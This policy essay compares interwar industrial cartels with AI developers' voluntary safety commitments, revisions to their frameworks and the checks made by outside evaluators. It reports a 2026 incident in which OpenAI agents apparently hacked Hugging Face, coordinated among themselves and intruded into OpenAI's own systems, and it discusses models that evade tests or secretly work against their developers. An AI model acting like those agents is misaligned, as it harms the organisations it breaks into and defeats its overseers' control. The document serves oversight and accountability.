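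Factories had to send samples of their bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland, which measured how long they lasted. A factory whose bulbs burned for too long or not long enough owed a fine that grew with the distance from the standard. The historian Markus Krajewski, who studied the cartel's records, found that the average life of the members' bulbs fell by a third, from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34. Some manufacturers tried to get round the rule by selling bulbs designed for a slightly higher voltage than the local supply, which made them run cooler in customers' homes and last longer. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained that the practice was hurting the cartel's total sales.

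Critics accuse Phoebus of making bulbs fail sooner so that people would have to buy more. The defence is that a hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. By the usual engineering approximation, running a bulb at 5 percent below its rated voltage roughly doubles its life, but cuts its light by about a sixth and its power use by only about 8 percent. Getting the same amount of light then takes nearly a tenth more electricity. Where electricity is expensive and bulbs are cheap, a shorter-lived bulb may save the customer money.

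In 1951, Britain's Monopolies Commission rejected the claim that the Phoebus cartel had shortened the life of light bulbs to sell more. It concluded that no single lifespan was right for every customer, that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise, and that British bulbs had been designed to last about that long before Phoebus existed.

The trade-off between lifespan and efficiency explains why a manufacturer would choose 1,000 hours, but it less easily explains why one should be fined for choosing 1,500. A customer with a lamp in a high stairwell might accept a dimmer bulb to avoid changing it as often. Supporters of a common standard could reply that long life is easy to advertise while poor efficiency is hard to notice in a shop, so manufacturers might have competed by promoting the durability of dim bulbs. Philips's complaint about sales suggests that revenue mattered too, so the standard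 may have been both sensible engineering and good business for the cartel.

Whatever the motive, the Phoebus cartel shows that competitors can hold each other to a technical standard across many countries. Its members agreed on a numerical target, submitted samples and had them tested by a laboratory that no single factory controlled.

### What private policing leaned on

Voluntary restraint could collapse quickly. In the autumn of 1926, just as the steel cartel was starting, Lancashire cotton spinners voted by a large majority to work only one week in three. The Economic Review reported at the time that the scheme broke down after a single day and that the spinners' federation told them to go back to a 24-hour week. The scheme may have failed because the coal strike seemed likely to end soon, which gave mill owners less reason to hold back. The ballot showed that most spinners wanted the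 industry to cut output, but it did not make any of them willing to do so alone.

More durable cartels had outside support, most directly from the courts. In 1897 Germany's supreme civil court upheld a contract among Saxon wood-pulp producers and let their association collect the agreed penalty from a member that had sold independently. After that, German cartels could sue their members much as any party to a contract could. In the United States, by contrast, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited agreements in restraint of trade, and British courts refused to enforce those they considered unreasonable.

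Even in Germany, the state attached conditions to its enforcement of cartel contracts. A decree of 1923 let a member leave a cartel for an important reason and required cartels to get permission from the head of a special court before seizing a member's deposit or organising a boycott. According to the League of Nations review by Tschierschky (1932), a further decree of July 1930 let the authorities intervene against price agreements they considered uneconomic. In January 1932 the government ordered a 10 percent cut in prices fixed by cartels.

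International cartels could count on much less help, because no court had clear authority over all their members. *Monopoly Menace* describes them as operating beyond the reach of national law. That is one reason a common fund was so useful to the steelmakers. If a member refused to pay a fine, the others could draw on money of its that they already held, instead of suing in a foreign court.

Tariffs helped cartels by keeping foreign competitors out of the home market. This protection let German steelmakers charge more than the world price and make independent firms comply. Many smaller rolling mills bought their raw steel from the large producers, so a mill that defied the cartel risked losing its supply. Barbezat explains that this pressure worked less well in France and Belgium, where many independent mills fought the cartels.

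Patents gave members another reason to stay. In the chemical industry, a firm that left a network of licensing agreements could lose its partners and its access to new technical information. The threat of exclusion was strong because outsiders could not easily get these benefits. The Kilgore committee's *International cartels and world peace*, a condensed study from a US Senate inquiry, argues that such arrangements could outlast the patents because the contracts also covered future inventions.

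Joint sales offices went further than either courts or patents, since they could prevent a breach. If every order passes through one office, a firm cannot secretly sell more than its share. It can still leave or refuse to join, but only openly.

### Why cartels ended

The steel and light bulb cartels are only two cases, and they are famous partly because they left good records. Levenstein and Suslow compare a wide range of studies and find that cartels lasted about five years on average. That average combines the many cartels that collapsed early with another large group that lasted between five and ten years.

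Cheating ended fewer cartels than the theory in the previous section might suggest. Cartels sometimes broke up because members cheated or could not monitor one another, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement to changing conditions were larger problems. Even price wars, which look like punishment for cheating, often came from failed bargaining. In the steel cartel, for example, everyone knew how much steel Germany was making, but the members could not agree on how much it should make.

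A cartel's two main problems are bargaining among members and competition from newcomers. Bargaining can become easier as members gain experience, and in some industries firms formed successive cartels, each lasting longer than the last. The danger from newcomers grows over time, because high prices attract them but they need time to build factories. The Phoebus light bulb cartel, for example, faced competition from cheap Japanese bulbs made by producers outside the cartel.

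The cartels that lasted had usually monitored their members through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other or to a third party, which may be why cheating destroyed few of them. In successful cartels, senior executives often set policy while lower-level managers handled routine checks and disputes. Industries with many small firms could also sustain a cartel, but they almost always relied on a trade association to do so.

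The evidence is incomplete because cartels are often secret, and some samples contain only those that prosecutors caught, which may differ from the ones that escaped. Some cartels also survived on paper for years with little effect on prices, so a long life doesn't show that a cartel succeeded. The steel pact, for example, still existed in 1929, when its own leaders regarded it as a façade.

### What carries over to safety

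Both cartels regulated something their members could count. A ton of steel and an hour of burning time are the same in every factory, so members argued about the size of the quota or the fine and seldom about whether someone had broken the rules. Some safety promises can also be countable, such as giving outside testers access to a model for at least 30 days before release or reporting a serious accident within 72 hours. Even a good measure can fail to capture what it is meant to control. The higher-voltage bulbs, for example, could meet the standard in the laboratory and still last longer in people's homes.

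Routine reporting also carries over to safety. The steelmakers asked each other for figures even when there was no scandal, and from 1930 the sales offices received them every week. A safety body that collected the same information from every firm on a fixed schedule could notice a problem without first accusing anyone. But steelmakers had a commercial reason to study each other's figures, and developers may not, so someone other than the competitors needs to read the reports.

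Money held in advance is perhaps the most useful device. A safety association could require each member to leave a deposit with an independent trustee and forfeit it after a proven breach. The association would then not have to collect a fine from a member that had decided to leave. The steel fund also shows how such a system can fail. Its members set the fine low enough for large firms to pay, and when the largest group kept breaking its quota, they reduced the fine further. To deter breaches, the size of a deposit would have to depend on what a firm gains by breaking the rule, and members should not be able to agree among themselves to lower it.

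A payment between members could compensate them for lost steel sales, but it does nothing for a bystander injured by an unsafe product. If developers could skip a test by paying a fixed fee, those who collected the fee might be satisfied while the danger to everyone else remained. Those who enforce some safety rules therefore need the power to stop an activity, not just charge for it. The sales offices had that power when they told a group to withdraw from the market.

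Cartel members also gained from each other's obedience, since limiting steel output raised prices and making bulbs burn out sooner increased sales. Members of a safety pact often have no such gain. Tariffs and patents could hold a cartel together because members wanted access to the protected markets and the technology. An AI safety body would have to offer something comparable, such as shared research or insurance, before its members had much reason to fear expulsion.

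German wood-pulp producers could once ask a court to make a cartel member pay, but cartels are now illegal almost everywhere. A competition authority could treat a promise by competitors to delay their products as an agreement to restrict supply, so AI developers that set up a similar system of quotas and fines might first need the government's permission.

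## What AI developers have promised, and how the promises are changed

AI developers have mostly promised activities, such as testing a model, publishing a report or hiring an auditor, whereas the steelmakers of 1926 promised one another to stay within a number of tons. A word or two can decide whether a promise of an activity can be broken. Governments have announced three sets of joint promises: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House accord of September 2026. Several developers also have their own safety frameworks, which each company can revise by itself.

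### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments on 21 July 2023. According to the White House's public fact sheet, which AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". Most readers would take that to mean all the companies' AI systems.

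The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, is narrower. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a company releases its model. The first reading covers nearly every large model since. Under the second, a company that releases a model slightly weaker than the best rival model has not promised to test it, even if it is unusually good at biology.

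The clause on public reports is among the most precise. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a company has released a model without a report, but the companies set no deadline, so a missing report may only be late.

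By contrast, it is hard to imagine how a company could break the last of the eight commitments, which is to support the development of AI systems that can "help meet society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer. A developer that sells its model to a hospital has arguably kept this commitment already, and it would have sold the model anyway.

The testing commitment lies between these extremes. The companies committed to red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) and to giving "significant attention" to risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to draw on independent experts, but did not say how many, for how long or with what access. A company would clearly be in breach if it did no testing, but it could claim to have complied after hiring a single expert for an afternoon. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did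 not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The companies also wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. A company can change its intentions without breaking a promise, and the text does not specify whether a state or European law would end the commitments. Apple joined the 15 earlier signatories a year later, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

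### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments secured the next set of promises from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promises are usually worded as things the companies "will" do, and one had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, so a company that had published nothing by then had clearly broken that promise.

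The frameworks had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. In the most demanding promise in any of the joint texts, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A company would knowingly break that promise only if it found that its model exceeded a threshold, concluded that no safeguard would bring the risk down, and went ahead anyway. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, so it can usually avoid a finding that would bind it. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not agree on who should assess this. They promised to take advice on the thresholds from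 their home governments only "as appropriate".

Other clauses are easier to satisfy. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as the science evolves, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, so the revision clause, read literally, lets a company change even that promise if it gives its reasons. A narrower reading is also possible, in which an "approach" is only a method of keeping a promise.

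### How a capability threshold works

Most of the detail is in the companies' own frameworks. In August 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared several of these frameworks and found the same basic design in each (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). A company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model comes close to having it.

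Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four such thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

A company might test for this by asking two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. One group uses the model and the other only a search engine. Suppose the group with the model gets 60 percent of the steps right and the other group 25 percent. (These figures are invented.)

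The company then has to decide whether a gain of 35 percentage points is significant help, and the definition contains no number. The result could also mislead in either direction. Skilled users might get more out of the model than the volunteers did, or the real task might be much harder than the harmless one.

If the company finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Anthropic must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic writes that the details may change but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Removing the classifiers without replacing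 them would breach that commitment.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, keep it for internal use or stop training it. A threshold restricts the company only if finding that a model has crossed it limits this decision, for example by preventing the company from releasing a dangerous model without adequate protections.

Numbers make a threshold more precise, but not always easy to check. Anthropic's highest threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerated to twice the normal rate and automation was a plausible cause.

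Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply the test, Anthropic must estimate how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that, and an outsider with a different estimate could reach a different finding from the same data.

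### The accord of 2026 and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 describes four layers of oversight that every developer of frontier models "should" have: internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories promise to do this only near the end of the accord, where, as Republic World quotes them, they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord contains no capability thresholds.

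In one respect the companies promised more than in 2023, when their testing commitment concerned public releases and so did not clearly cover models still in training. The accord's controls apply "during training and deployment", and the companies are to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If the accord had been in force in July 2026, it would have covered the OpenAI models that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

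On a strict reading of "ensure", that attack would have been a breach, because any unintended intrusion shows that the company failed. A company would probably say that it had promised to maintain robust controls, and that even these sometimes fail. The accord does not settle which reading is correct, and the National Law Review analysis notes that it also leaves open what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

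The original document had no firm deadlines either, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports. A company without an auditor could therefore always say it was still looking for one. On 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration agreed on dates for some of the steps. The table gives the wording CNA reported. "Agreed to" is CNA's phrase, and the other two are quotations from the White House.

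| Promise | Date | Wording | What would clearly be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | No team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | No auditor hired |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | No announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to having in place" | No standards |
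| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Only a failure to try |

Outsiders can use these dates to identify a company that does nothing, but can less easily identify one that does only the minimum. By the end of December a company must announce how it will introduce controls, but it need not have them yet. A month later it must have minimum standards, but even very low ones would meet that deadline.

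News reports can make a promise sound firmer than it is. The News International writes that the companies "must" hold the committee's first meeting by the end of January, but the White House wrote only that they would aim to do so.

### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and five of the nine versions took effect between February and July 2026. Version 3.0, dated 24 February, made the largest change.

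Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

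Anthropic has since separated the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. In Version 3.4, which keeps this structure, Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and what it commits to itself depends on the threshold. At the lowest threshold, Anthropic expects to follow its own recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. The gap is wider for models that could help a well-funded team develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers have safeguards that even such a team could not reliably get round, while it promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use. At the highest threshold, it recommends that developers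 make a strong case that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use a stolen model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which may or may not achieve that.

Anthropic now offers more information in place of the promise to stop. It publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review them. Failing to publish a Risk Report would be a breach. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards the goals in it, but these are "not hard commitments", so missing one would not be a breach.

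Readers may learn more about Anthropic's models from the reports than they would have under the old policy. But the reports do not oblige the company to stop when the findings are bad. It can publish an alarming assessment, argue that the benefits outweigh the risks, and continue.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this could make the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

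The models of competition described earlier support part of this argument. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduced the risk, though much less than a common rule would have. For a lone pause to make the world more dangerous, the careful developer must contribute something at the frontier that it could not contribute from behind, such as safety research that its rivals would use. That is possible, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that would lose a great deal of money by pausing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to doing so, which is another reason to doubt that a lone pause would increase the danger.

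Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection is that Anthropic removed the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it when doing so required a large sacrifice. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen", but it removed the promise because that situation looked likely enough to prepare for. In the company's defence, withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when the time comes.

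It is also debatable whether the new policy fits the Seoul commitments. In signing them, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and that promise did not depend on what rivals did. But the Seoul text lets signatories revise their approaches if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic has done. On the looser reading of this clause, Anthropic has kept to the commitments even though it no longer makes the promise in the same form.

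### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already tied its safeguards to its competitors' behaviour. It described early work on its Preparedness Framework in October 2023 (AGORA, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, 2023). In the April 2025 version, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

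This makes some sense, because if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, refusing to explain it in a different product prevents less harm than before. OpenAI's conditions also require it to announce any change. But for most of the conditions, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, and a second unprotected system may still add to the danger if it is better, cheaper or easier to use than the first.

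Such clauses can also set off a chain of reductions. Suppose three developers each have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases a comparable system with safeguards rated 3. If all three have a clause like OpenAI's, each may lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer. If they do, one company's release will have led three others to halve their safeguards without breaking their policies.

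Anthropic's policy contains a condition that works in the opposite direction. The company commits to following its industry-wide recommendations where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". This resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's work in which each firm matches its rival's pace, and it could support joint restraint if several developers adopted it. But developers that cannot see each other's safeguards may lack that confidence, so they may all wait for evidence that the others have started, even if all are willing to do more.

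### Who should write the rules

People who favor letting companies write their own rules usually argue that companies know more than officials and can move faster. There is evidence for both claims. Anthropic published its first policy two months after the White House commitments, and the signatories at Seoul gave themselves about nine months to produce frameworks. In December 2026 companies agreed to hire auditors within four weeks, which few legislatures could have required so quickly. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

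Companies can also correct their own rules when the science changes. The 2023 White House text defined the frontier by naming models that developers soon surpassed, and a statute that did the same would have needed amending almost at once. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A law that required today's tests might oblige companies to keep running them after every new model could pass them or detect that it was being tested.

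This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against having a law at all. According to the National Law Review analysis, a duty to have effective controls and independent testing could age much better than a rule on how to build a model. Legislators could impose that duty and leave the choice of tests to people who understand them. Anthropic itself thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

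Not all revisions follow from new science. Anthropic gave a scientific reason for replacing its fixed safety levels with a general demand for strong safety arguments when it said it could not specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. But it gave up its promise to pause on its own because of what its rivals might do, which is a commercial and strategic reason, even if it is a sound one. The freedom to correct a bad test also lets a company drop a promise just when it becomes burdensome, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which is happening.

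A company can separate, at least roughly, the freedom to improve its safeguards from the freedom to weaken them. It could remain free to replace a test or strengthen a safeguard overnight, but need an independent body's consent to weaken one. Or it could give six months' notice of any weaker rule and keep the old one for models already in training. With six months' notice, Anthropic's earlier promise would have bound it until late August 2026. The company would have run more risk of falling behind, and an unwise safeguard would have taken longer to remove, but its rivals and the public would have known that the promise could not disappear in the week when it was needed. The Seoul signatories have committed to much less, since they need only explain a change in public, without waiting or getting anyone's agreement.

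## Who checks whether AI developers keep their promises

Some of the promises AI developers make are easy to check. For example, anyone can find out whether a company has published a safety framework or a report on its newest model.

Other numbers exist only in a company's own records, such as how many employees can copy a model's weights or how many days outside testers had with a model before its release. An outsider with access to those records could check these numbers too, but would still have to use judgement to decide whether the company had kept a promise of "robust" controls.

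A test score is only a clue to how a model will behave once people use it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about a model outside the settings of the test.

### What companies disclose

A developer knows more about its own conduct than anyone else does, and it pays for its own investigations and decides what to publish. However, it can report only what it has noticed. When OpenAI's agents were hacking Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It could not have disclosed the attack while it was happening, however honest it was.

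OpenAI later published a technical report on the episode, which had lasted about two months, though no rule required it to. The company wrote that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. In a New York Times article that ran in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

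Companies also exchange information in private. In the 2023 White House commitments, they promised to share what they learned about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members have a selfish reason to want these warnings, since an attack on one may soon hit the others.

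But warning others about a new danger is different from admitting to a broken promise. The Forum does not seem to give its members anything like the steel cartel's weekly sales reports. OpenAI is a member, yet it complained in 2026 that it could not compare its standards with those of other labs. The public learns even less, since a company may not be free to publish what another company has told it in confidence.

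Rivals have tested each other's models at least once. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. Competitors are skilled enough to find such faults and have some reason to publicise them. But these tests examined how models already on the market behaved, not whether either company had followed its safety framework.

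### Scores based on public documents

Researchers outside the companies can compare what developers promised with what they have published, and they need nobody's permission to do so or to publish what they find. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

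The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Across the three indicators for this commitment, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points.

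A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Some signatories develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. Others may keep quiet about their defences to avoid helping thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. Conversely, a company can earn a point by describing a security programme that it runs badly.

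*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of 12 companies' promises. It compared their safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have promised much more without devising new practices.

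The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that a company should have paused and didn't.

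The median score of 18 percent measures how much a typical framework contains against a demanding benchmark, not how many promises a typical company keeps. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could raise its score by writing a better framework, even if it then ignored the framework, and could lower its score by openly deleting a promise it no longer expected to keep. Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates the February 2026 version of its framework, in which it made roughly that kind of deletion.

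*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria. The AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also covers safety practices outside these frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six areas. A broader index can catch more omissions, but without access to a company's records, graders using either one still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

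OpenAI scored highest in one study and Anthropic in the other, and in 2026 models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. The studies didn't claim to predict such accidents, but a high score is evidently weak evidence that a company controls its models well.

Better disclosure would make the scores more useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, describing what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Outsiders could then at least tell which commitments companies claim changed what they did.

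### Government testers and employees

Government institutes can test a model before its release without a developer's money, but they need the developer's cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to models before and after release. Haven (2024) notes in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that an earlier agreement with the British institute had produced uneven results. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept to it, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had provided any model before release.

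In June 2026 President Trump ordered another voluntary system for government review of AI models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As long as government access is voluntary, a developer can refuse to hand over its next model. Testing a model also checks only some of its developer's promises. A test can show that the model is dangerous, but not whether the developer guards the weights or has an independent board committee.

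Employees can see those things, but they risk their jobs by talking about them. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

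Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, the dismissals have weakened this channel, whatever the reason for them, because evaluators who don't know where to look depend on the people who did the work to tell them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside evaluators, most of whom work for small non-profits, can use their own expertise to examine a company's private records. They usually test what a model can do or whether it behaves badly, but they can also review the company's safety procedures, which comes closer to checking whether it keeps its promises.

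A review of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside checks depend on the access a developer grants. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them to its San Francisco offices for two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could read the agents' logs only on the premises.

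METR said it took no payment for the work, in a statement beSpacific (2026) reposted. But OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models the team used to analyse the logs. METR estimated that this was worth about $400,000, according to comments on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

OpenAI also set the period under review, and the team concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The terms excluded earlier incidents, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the New York Times that the later intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. The public therefore got an independent account of the agents' actions during one week, but no independent finding on whether OpenAI had kept its safety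 promises before the attack or corrected its failures afterwards.

The researchers had too little time to read the evidence themselves. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 transcripts, which they called extremely long. If all three had worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 55 a day, or one every 15 minutes for 14 hours. They used AI for much of the reading, mainly a model that had played a minor part in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

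Some of the evidence was also unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and stated that its own researchers had no access to it. The team could therefore read what the model had written, but could not question it or rerun it under different conditions to test an explanation.

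Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told the Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would probably have published a less accurate account.

OpenAI could redact METR's report. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, which gives readers some idea of how much they matter. One LessWrong commenter argued against calling a review independent if its subject can edit it and decide whether to invite the authors back. Another thought the review was much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point. METR uncovered details that OpenAI had not published, but it acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on "strong working relationships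 with companies". That dependence could make an evaluator more cautious even if the company makes no edits.

Developers have good reasons to keep sensitive records on their premises. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, targeted it in a sustained campaign in May 2026. METR also accidentally exposed a database tool around the same time. These risks justify guarding the logs, but they are a weaker reason to restrict a review to one week of a two-month incident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also have trade secrets.

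### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could observe a model's development instead of arriving after an accident. By early December both companies had made arrangements with outside groups, but the terms differed substantially.

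The table draws on Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* for METR's work at Anthropic and on Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* for Accenture's. Its information on the OpenAI agreements, which date from 16 November, comes from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
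|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents or safety practices | Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, but not to user data, legal data or model architecture |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions | A team of six works for four months and publishes two reports |
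| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

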